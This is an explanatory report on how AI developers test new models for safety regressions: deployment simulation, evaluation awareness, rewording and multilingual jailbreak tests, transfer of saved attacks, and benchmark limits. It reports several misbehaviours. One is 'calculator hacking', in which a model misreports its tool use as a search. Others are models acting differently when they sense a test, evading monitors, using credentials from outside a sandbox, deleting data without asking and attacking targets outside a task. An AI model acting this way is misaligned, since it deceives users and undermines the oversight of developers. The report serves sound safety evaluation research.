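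5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user spends six messages describing a quarrel with a neighbour, then asks for a letter. The candidate model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's replies, and writes only the next reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

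The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business and API customers, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use rather than all use of these models.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing or misreporting the results of a search or another tool.

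Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two baselines. The first used scores on the challenging prompts, which covered nine of the 11 content categories. To forecast real rates from these scores, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The second baseline assumed that each new model would misbehave as often as the last.

### How well it predicted the direction of change

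A regression test should at least predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Three upgrades and nine categories gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the right direction for seven of those 13 (54%), little better than chance, while the simulation did so for 12 (92%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

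Saturation explains part of the gap. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model violated the policy on any prompt, so the suite could not show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the challenging prompts were right in seven of ten cases and the simulation in nine. On the 14 smaller changes, the challenging prompts did slightly better than the simulation, with nine right compared with eight.

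The methods still give different results in two cases, both involving help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the violation rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A gate with a margin of two percentage points would have flagged this improvement as a regression.

The challenging prompts and the simulation both missed a regression on sexual content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, violations fell on both tests but rose in real use from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

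### How well it predicted the rates

The simulation can also forecast how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

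| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These rates are far lower than those in the suite. GPT-5.4 violated the harassment policy on 21% of the challenging prompts but in 0.06% of real replies, a more than 300-fold difference.

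The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, including that the simulation would beat both baselines on an overall score. If a grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score for that behaviour is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and a forecast that is much too low gets a heavy penalty. The simulation scored better than the no-change guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the main hypothesis. A few common behaviours dominate this average. Excluding only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding only lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

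The no-change guess did well because nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. But it is useless for a release gate because it can never predict a regression. For eight of the 11 behaviours that changed more, the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change guess.

The simulation beat the challenging prompts on the overall score (p = 0.047), but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers filed their first forecasts in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, which were not significantly better than either baseline. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, which raised the p-value from its original 0.006. They say the final result should not count as confirmation.

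### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. For example, if a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model might type the calculation into the browser and present this as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

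The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no test had a category for it because nobody had anticipated it. A suite of harmful requests would probably not have revealed it, since ordinary questions can provoke it. A model could have passed every category and still had the fault, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it before the real release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in these releases. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculate that this rules out new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000, provided that the audit never misses anything that occurs at least ten times, an assumption that one past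 success does little to support.

The simulation forecast calculator hacking poorly, even though there was a category for it. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted that figure would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

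### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer requests from a sample of its own past conversations. The model and the requests then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. They compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to requests from GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of the change in requests.

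Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. A developer can fix software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. But the two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

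The rate of a behaviour in real use also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, though updates to system prompts may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge model then compared the real and simulated sessions and picked the one more likely to be real. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.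 This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model imitating the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations to forecast rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would do better.

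Estimates from public chat data are useful to an outside auditor, who would otherwise have none, but they are too inaccurate to enforce a narrow margin. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But its errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents and tools as for the rest. Larger errors are to be expected there, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

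Auditors also lack access to a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on these behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But some kinds of dishonesty depend on what the model intended, and a grader may not be able to detect them from the final answer alone.

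### The first use as a regression check

OpenAI first reported deployment simulation in a system card in March 2026, as a pilot for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrote the last reply in a sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies.

OpenAI used the results mainly to check for regressions, and said it would have investigated if the most important categories had become substantially worse. In a release gate, this would be a warning that triggers a review. OpenAI gives no threshold for it in the card, and claims only that a very large increase in misbehaviour was unlikely. It also warns that traffic and graders change over time, and that the simulation cannot fully reproduce real use.

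The estimates exclude the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in practice. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in real use, more than the estimate. The comparison is rough because safeguards and grading may not have been handled the same way in both figures.

A developer needs to test both the model and the whole system, including any filters, because one can become safer while the other becomes less safe. Suppose the baseline model produces 100 violations per 100,000 replies and a filter catches 80% of them, so 20 reach users. The candidate produces 150, but a better filter catches 90%, so 15 reach users. The product is safer even though the model is worse, and a customer who uses the model without the filter would receive 50% more violations than before.

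In some products, the safeguards change which model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has filters that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and most biology research, and that Anthropic answers them with an older model. Testing Fable 5.2 alone would not show what users who make such requests receive.

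### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, because the model may behave better during the test than with real users. It can also distort the comparison between two models, since the newer one may recognise more of the tests.

Suppose the baseline recognises half the prompts in a suite as tests and never violates the policy on those, but violates it on 4% of the rest. Its measured violation rate is 2%. The candidate recognises three quarters of the prompts and violates the policy on 6% of the rest, so its measured rate is 1.5%. The measured rate falls, but with real users, when neither model suspects a test, the violation rate would rise from 4% to 6%.

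Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from constructed tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file name often revealed that a record came from a test.

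A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also used a monitor to check the model's reasoning. In tests of honesty and rule-following, the model mentioned being tested for its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. Metagaming, a broader measure that covers reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the answer, appeared in 62% to 76% of the same tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

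The constructed tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding and exam questions, so the figures may not apply to a suite of harmful requests. OpenAI says many of its tests use real conversations and avoid the problem. A handwritten suite is probably more exposed to it.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13% of one set of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that went with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement over them. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon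 afterwards, because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Models have voiced awareness of being tested more often since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

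In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. In tests of whether a model would break out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The increased suspicion makes it harder to tell how much of this improvement would carry over to real use.

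Counting only the times a model mentions being tested probably understates how often it is aware of being tested. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words. OpenAI had a related problem with o3. In one test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between an intermediate version and the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

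Deployment simulation makes models less aware that they are being tested, but it may not remove that awareness, particularly in newer models and agents. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

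Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, although the check cannot account for awareness that the models did not voice. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, a regression that the total alone would not have shown.

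### Why rare, grave harms still need stress tests

Like any test of limited size, a simulation can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Even a larger sample of past conversations would also miss requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them, and methods that attackers will adopt after release. Stress tests fill some of this gap by deliberately placing a model in dangerous situations. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra carried out malicious actions against targets outside the task, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly,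 it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Evaluation awareness also complicates this result, but here it could make the model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew to be fake, the test would be weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute did not assume that Astra's attacks were limited in this way, because other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents.

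Stress tests and simulation therefore belong in different parts of a gate. A single grave failure in a stress test may be enough to block the release, while simulation is better for estimating how often users will encounter more common failures.

### Monitoring after release

Only monitoring can show how the finished system behaves with its actual users, including any new uses they find for it. If a developer publishes expected rates before release and runs the same graders during monitoring, outsiders can see which predictions were wrong, as they can for calculator hacking.

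Comparing rates before and after a release can mislead because traffic changes at the same time. The developer can avoid this by releasing the candidate to a random share of users while the rest keep the baseline. Both models then receive traffic shaped by the same news events, school terms and product changes.

Monitoring can also limit harm if somebody is ready to act on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an automated monitor that covers all external use of the model with tools. But it also reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. A low flag rate after release could therefore mean the model is behaving well or the monitor has become less effective.

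OpenAI warns that developers who repeatedly turn failures found by monitoring into tests, and improve the model against them, may favour models that misbehave only where they are not monitored. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations, where privacy rules allow, gives developers some chance of finding failures the monitor missed.

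## Whether a pass extends to prompts outside the suite

A model that refuses every harassment prompt in a suite may still help someone frighten a colleague. That person will not use the tester's wording. They may write in Hausa, spread the request over ten messages, or ask an agent to send a threat instead of asking for a draft.

Refusing the listed prompts is therefore not the same as avoiding the harm, and Yu and colleagues complain that benchmark designers often confuse the two. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9% of its hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, the public collection of chats. Multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 messages and one unrefused hateful request in 15,000. That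 is a sixfold difference, although the failure rates differ only about twofold. The calculation still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's versions of them.

### Turning a developer's claims into tests

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, examined how well refusals survive rewording in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Specification-based testing treats a developer's published statements about a product as requirements, then looks for inputs that break them. The method has five steps:

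1. Software extracts candidate statements from the two models' system cards. Three researchers read them and identify 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias.
2. The researchers keep the 29 claims that an outsider could check by sending prompts. Most of the others concern the model's internal workings or tests that outsiders cannot repeat.
3. They match each claim to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 harmful requests.
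4. A program rewords 97 of these prompts. It swaps in synonyms, adds or removes a describing word, changes "I" to "a person", paraphrases the request or replaces the group of people mentioned.
5. Both models answer the originals and 1,836 rewordings. Automated graders flag each case where a model refused the original but complied with a rewording, and people check the flags.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The graders flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance, but people confirmed only 19. In about half of the flagged cases, the reworded prompt was no longer a request for the same harmful thing. In many others, the model had not really complied. A developer who reworded a suite automatically and trusted the graders would have counted about 16 times as many failures as people confirmed.

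The 19 confirmed cases came from 11 of the 167 pairs of a model and a prompt it had refused (6.6%). Each pair averaged about 20 rewordings, and about 1 rewording in 180 drew a confirmed harmful answer. The refusals were therefore fairly robust to any single rewording, but less so to a user who keeps trying. The true figures could be higher, because people read only the flagged answers.

The confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the method could test by looking for refusals. One of the six was Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declines questions it could answer, but that this does not "produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused to list the most offensive slurs a user could direct at black people. It did list slurs in response to a reworded prompt about which ones "will be used" against Asian Americans, suggesting that the list might help with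 education or content moderation. It did so again in all four reruns.

This example is weaker than it looks because the rewording changed the group and also dropped the user's plan to use the slurs, so a content moderator could plausibly ask the second question. A fairer test of unequal treatment would change only the group. Anthropic's claim also summarised a question-answering test of bias that included no requests for slurs.

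The third step may be the most useful for someone building a regression suite. Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no matching prompt in SORRY-Bench, even though the benchmark covers the same broad subjects. A developer can run the same check on its own suite and write prompts for the claims the suite doesn't test.

### When only the form changes

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, made larger changes. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, Chinese, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or 2025, on every version.

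The average rate of harmful answers varied little between forms, staying between 8% and 13%, but different requests failed in different forms. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example. It gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording and to no more than 14.3% in any other form, but 27.8% of the requests drew a harmful answer in at least one form.

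Chance does not seem to explain this. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models at temperature 0, no safe answer became harmful. The models also newly refused 6% to 18% of harmless prompts in at least one reworded form.

Because the averages are stable, one wording per request can still give a fair estimate of the violation rate, but it cannot show whether the candidate has become more sensitive to wording than the baseline. A developer can test for this by writing each request in several forms and counting, for each model, the requests that draw a harmful answer in at least one form. The statistical test should treat the forms of one request as a group.

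### Other languages

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text, got them past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time.

The effect of a prompt's language on safety now varies greatly between models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models. Unsafe answers were more common in low-resource languages than in English by 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was under one point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

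Those small gaps may not hold for every language. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes of two older open models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. It reports that safety in every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English level, and that protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

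A model may fail to refuse a harmful request even when an internal signal distinguishes it from harmless ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found this in languages where models seldom refused. Strengthening the signal in Qwen2.5-7B restored many of the refusals. A test that asks a model to classify requests as harmful or harmless could therefore miss a regression in how it responds to them.

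A translated suite can also make a model look safer than it is. In the main study by Lee and colleagues, prompts about national security and public safety drew less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Many of the prompts contained jailbreak wording, which may have lost some of its force in translation. When the researchers replaced these prompts with direct requests, the gap shrank for closed models, and open models gave more harmful answers in Korean than in English. A developer therefore needs native speakers to adapt the prompts and should include plain requests as well as translated attacks.

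### Longer conversations and tools

Most of these tests send one message and grade one reply. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, even if its failure rate per reply stays the same. A model that violates the policy in 0.5% of its replies, independently each time, has almost a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 20 replies.

A user can also divide a harmful task into messages that each look acceptable, as the outside testers of Claude Fable 5.1 did. Conversation length may matter less for ordinary users, since simulating extra turns barely improved OpenAI's forecasts of real behaviour.

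An agent with tools can carry out a harmful request instead of just describing how, and attackers can target it with prompt injection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes for its user, and InjecAgent, which measures how often an agent resists hidden instructions. They then compared these scores with those from a jailbreak test without tools.

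After adjustment for general knowledge, models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to do better on AgentHarm. The rank correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a wide plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and performance on InjecAgent was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. Passing a suite of chat prompts is therefore some evidence that an agent will refuse harmful tasks, but very little evidence that it will resist hidden instructions.

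AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, had the best score of the 18 that completed all the main tests. A more capable candidate could score worse than its baseline because it completes harmful tasks that the baseline attempted but failed. The candidate would then be more dangerous, though no more likely to attempt such tasks. Recording attempts separately from completed tasks lets the developer see which has changed.

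### Why old attacks lose their force

Developers who add each successful attack to the suite accumulate attacks on past models. To measure how well these attacks transfer, Mitra saved the ones an automated attacker had developed against each of four generations of Gemma and replayed them on the other three. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of the replayed attacks drew a harmful answer, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation they were developed against.

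The attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. These percentages cover all the saved attacks, including those that never worked, so at most about 7% of the successful ones carried over. A developer who tested Gemma 4 with only the saved attacks would have found few problems, but when the attacker started afresh on Gemma 4, it succeeded five times as often as the saved attacks did.

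Attacks developed against newer generations of Google's models seldom worked on older ones either, so it is more likely that each set of attacks closely fits one model than that Google had repaired the old weaknesses. Many replayed attacks also avoided a refusal without producing anything harmful, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated the carry-over between models by a factor of six to 16.

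A search that adapts to the candidate finds failures that a fixed list misses. On each generation, Mitra's attacker succeeded roughly three to four times as often as the 400 original requests sent unchanged. The attacker had about 10,000 attempts per run and kept the best of each type, so its success rate does not describe ordinary use. The results also varied between runs, from 9.7% to 30.6% on Gemma 2. A developer who adds a search to the gate should give it the same number of attempts on both models and repeat it several times.

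### When the suite becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Yu and colleagues warn that benchmarks with fixed metrics are prone to this problem.

Suppose a model violates the policy on 4% of a suite's prompts and on 4% of fresh rewordings of them. The developer trains the model on the suite, and the two rates fall to 0.5% and 3.5%. Users write their own prompts, so the improvement they get is closer to the small drop on the rewordings than to the large drop on the suite. The developer can detect this by testing fresh rewordings at every release. If the gap between the two rates grows, the model has probably learned the specific prompts in the suite.

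A badly chosen score can reward a model that has learned nothing about safety at all. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and its labels are correct as often as unsafe records occur. If that share is π, its score is

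F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records and scored only 0.702. A developer could raise a model's score just by training it to label more records unsafe. Scoring the safe records separately would reveal this, just as the harmless prompts in a regression suite reveal over-refusal.

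### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise when nobody has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability, so a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and regarded anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

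| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

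The argument applies only weakly to a suite of harmful requests. The closest benchmarks in the table are the jailbreak tests, and a developer could not have expected to do better on those just by training a bigger model. The argument applies more strongly to a suite with categories for truthfulness or ethical knowledge, because a new version will usually improve on those anyway. A category with a high correlation can still be useful in a regression test, because a candidate that repeats more medical misconceptions than the baseline leaves its users worse off, whatever the cause.

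Later studies support the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. In Wang and colleagues' tests, R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Jailbreak resistance correlated with general knowledge at only 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability.

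These studies do not reproduce the negative correlation that Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks, which may have depended on the models and attacks they chose. Such correlations can change a great deal with the sample. Wang and colleagues first saw a strong tradeoff between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the tradeoff disappeared when they had 18 models. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's correlation with capability, and developers who do so should also state how many models were used to calculate it.

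### Why known failures are still worth testing for

The main reply to these criticisms is that a regression suite is meant to catch the return of known failures, which does happen. For example, OpenAI's fixed prompts revealed the losses on harassment and hate in GPT-5.2 Instant. A known failure can also be especially dangerous because anyone can copy a published attack, while finding a new one takes skill or computing power.

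Mitra's study supports this reply, despite its claim that static benchmarks would miss Gemma 3's decline entirely. The search-based attacker exposed many more weaknesses, but Gemma 3 was also the least safe of the four generations on the 400 unchanged requests.

The fixed list also needed only 400 answers per model, compared with about 10,000 for a single search. A developer could run a list of that size on every version it trains and run the searches only on versions it might release.

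## Why a pass is neither a certificate nor a ranking

Passing the gate does not imply that anyone has certified a model as safe, or that it is safer than rival models. Developers will usually want to announce a pass, however, and customers may read the announcement as making either claim.

### What a certificate needs

Suppose a school wants a homework assistant for twelve-year-olds, and a developer says the assistant's model passed every category of a safety regression suite. The table compares that pass with what the school would need from a certificate.

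| A certificate needs | A developer's suite usually offers |
|---|---|
| A stated requirement | A limit on how much worse the candidate may be than the baseline, often unpublished |
| A defined system and use | One configuration, which may lack the filters, tools or users of the finished product |
| An independent assessor | The developer's own staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Renewal after changes | A new run whenever the developer decides on one |

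The requirement is the easiest part to fix. The developer can publish what its gate requires and add absolute limits on violation rates. The school can then judge whether a 3% limit on self-harm violations is good enough for its pupils.

Defining the use is harder. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of a shared test from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. They say it does not evaluate the safety of models "in general", because a model's behavior and the standards it must meet can vary with who uses it and where. Their test covers one use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and they warn that a good result does not automatically extend to education, therapy or financial advice. A good result on a developer's suite written for adult users would not automatically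 extend to the school either.

An independent assessor must also be able to refuse the certificate. The outside evaluators who tested Claude Fable 5.1 informed the decision to launch it, but Anthropic made that decision.

MLCommons requires anyone who advertises a result to keep the system's weights, system prompt and safety features as they were during the test. A company that adds a new system prompt must present the system as untested. Under a rule like this, a certificate for a hosted model would lapse whenever the provider changed the model, and after a silent update the school would not know that it had lapsed.

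Companies can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI. The standard sets procedures, but MLCommons (2026) points out that it does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable. The school could buy from a certified company and still not know how often the assistant gives harmful answers.

### What benchmark makers disclaim

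People who build public safety tests are often more cautious about the results than the companies that quote them. Vidgen and colleagues write that their benchmark "only has negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good result shows only that the test found none. Taken literally, this understates the value of a clean run, which can be strong evidence against common failures. But the warning is fair for rare failures and for anything the prompts don't cover.

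They also withheld the names of the 13 models they tested and said that nobody should use this version to assess a real system. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that, while building that version, the team listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version, AILuminate.

AILuminate names the systems it grades and compares each one with a reference based on the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the version 1.0 results, which cover models from 2024. The table shows the scale and the number of systems at each grade in those results.

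| Grade | Violating answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | 0 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 4 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 8 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 2 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | 1 |

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says a good grade indicates relatively low risk within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free". The terms of service say the benchmark does not guarantee any system is safe or reliable, and MLCommons advises buyers not to rely on the grades alone. Yet the same page describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety given the current state of the art, which a hurried buyer could easily read as a certificate.

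AILuminate comes closer to certification than a developer's own suite does. MLCommons writes the standard, keeps 12,000 prompts per language hidden for the official test, and does not show developers which prompts their system failed. Any change to a system, even to its temperature setting, makes it a different system for the test. But MLCommons is only partly independent of the companies whose systems it grades. Employees of AI companies help to develop the benchmark, and MLCommons lists Google and Microsoft, which made four of the 15 graded systems, among the backers of its assurance work. MLCommons answers that it develops the tests in an open process and buys prompts from several outside suppliers.

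The test has other gaps that matter to a buyer. It covers only single messages, not longer conversations. It also does not check whether the answers are useful, so a system that refused everything could earn the top grade.

The grades are also too coarse for regression testing. If the reference violates the policy in 2% of its answers, models at 1.1% and 2.9% both receive "Good". An update that raised a system's rate from 1.1% to 2.9% would leave its grade unchanged but fail a test that allowed a one-point increase. An update from 0.99% to 1.01% would lower the grade, even though the difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

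In February 2026, MLCommons announced plans for a fuller assurance programme. Developers would be able to run private benchmarks before release, first for practice and then officially, and a risk label would present the results to non-specialists. The label could give the school an outside assessor and a common standard, but it would still need to cover twelve-year-olds and to expire when the developer changed the model.

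### What a review of 210 benchmarks found

Many other public tests have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they test, how they measure those risks and how they connect scores to real harm. Of these, 170 cover only risks their designers had already identified, and 33 search for new forms of a known risk. Five draw on well-documented problems from other areas of machine learning, such as models failing on unfamiliar kinds of data, and only two look for behaviour nobody foresaw.

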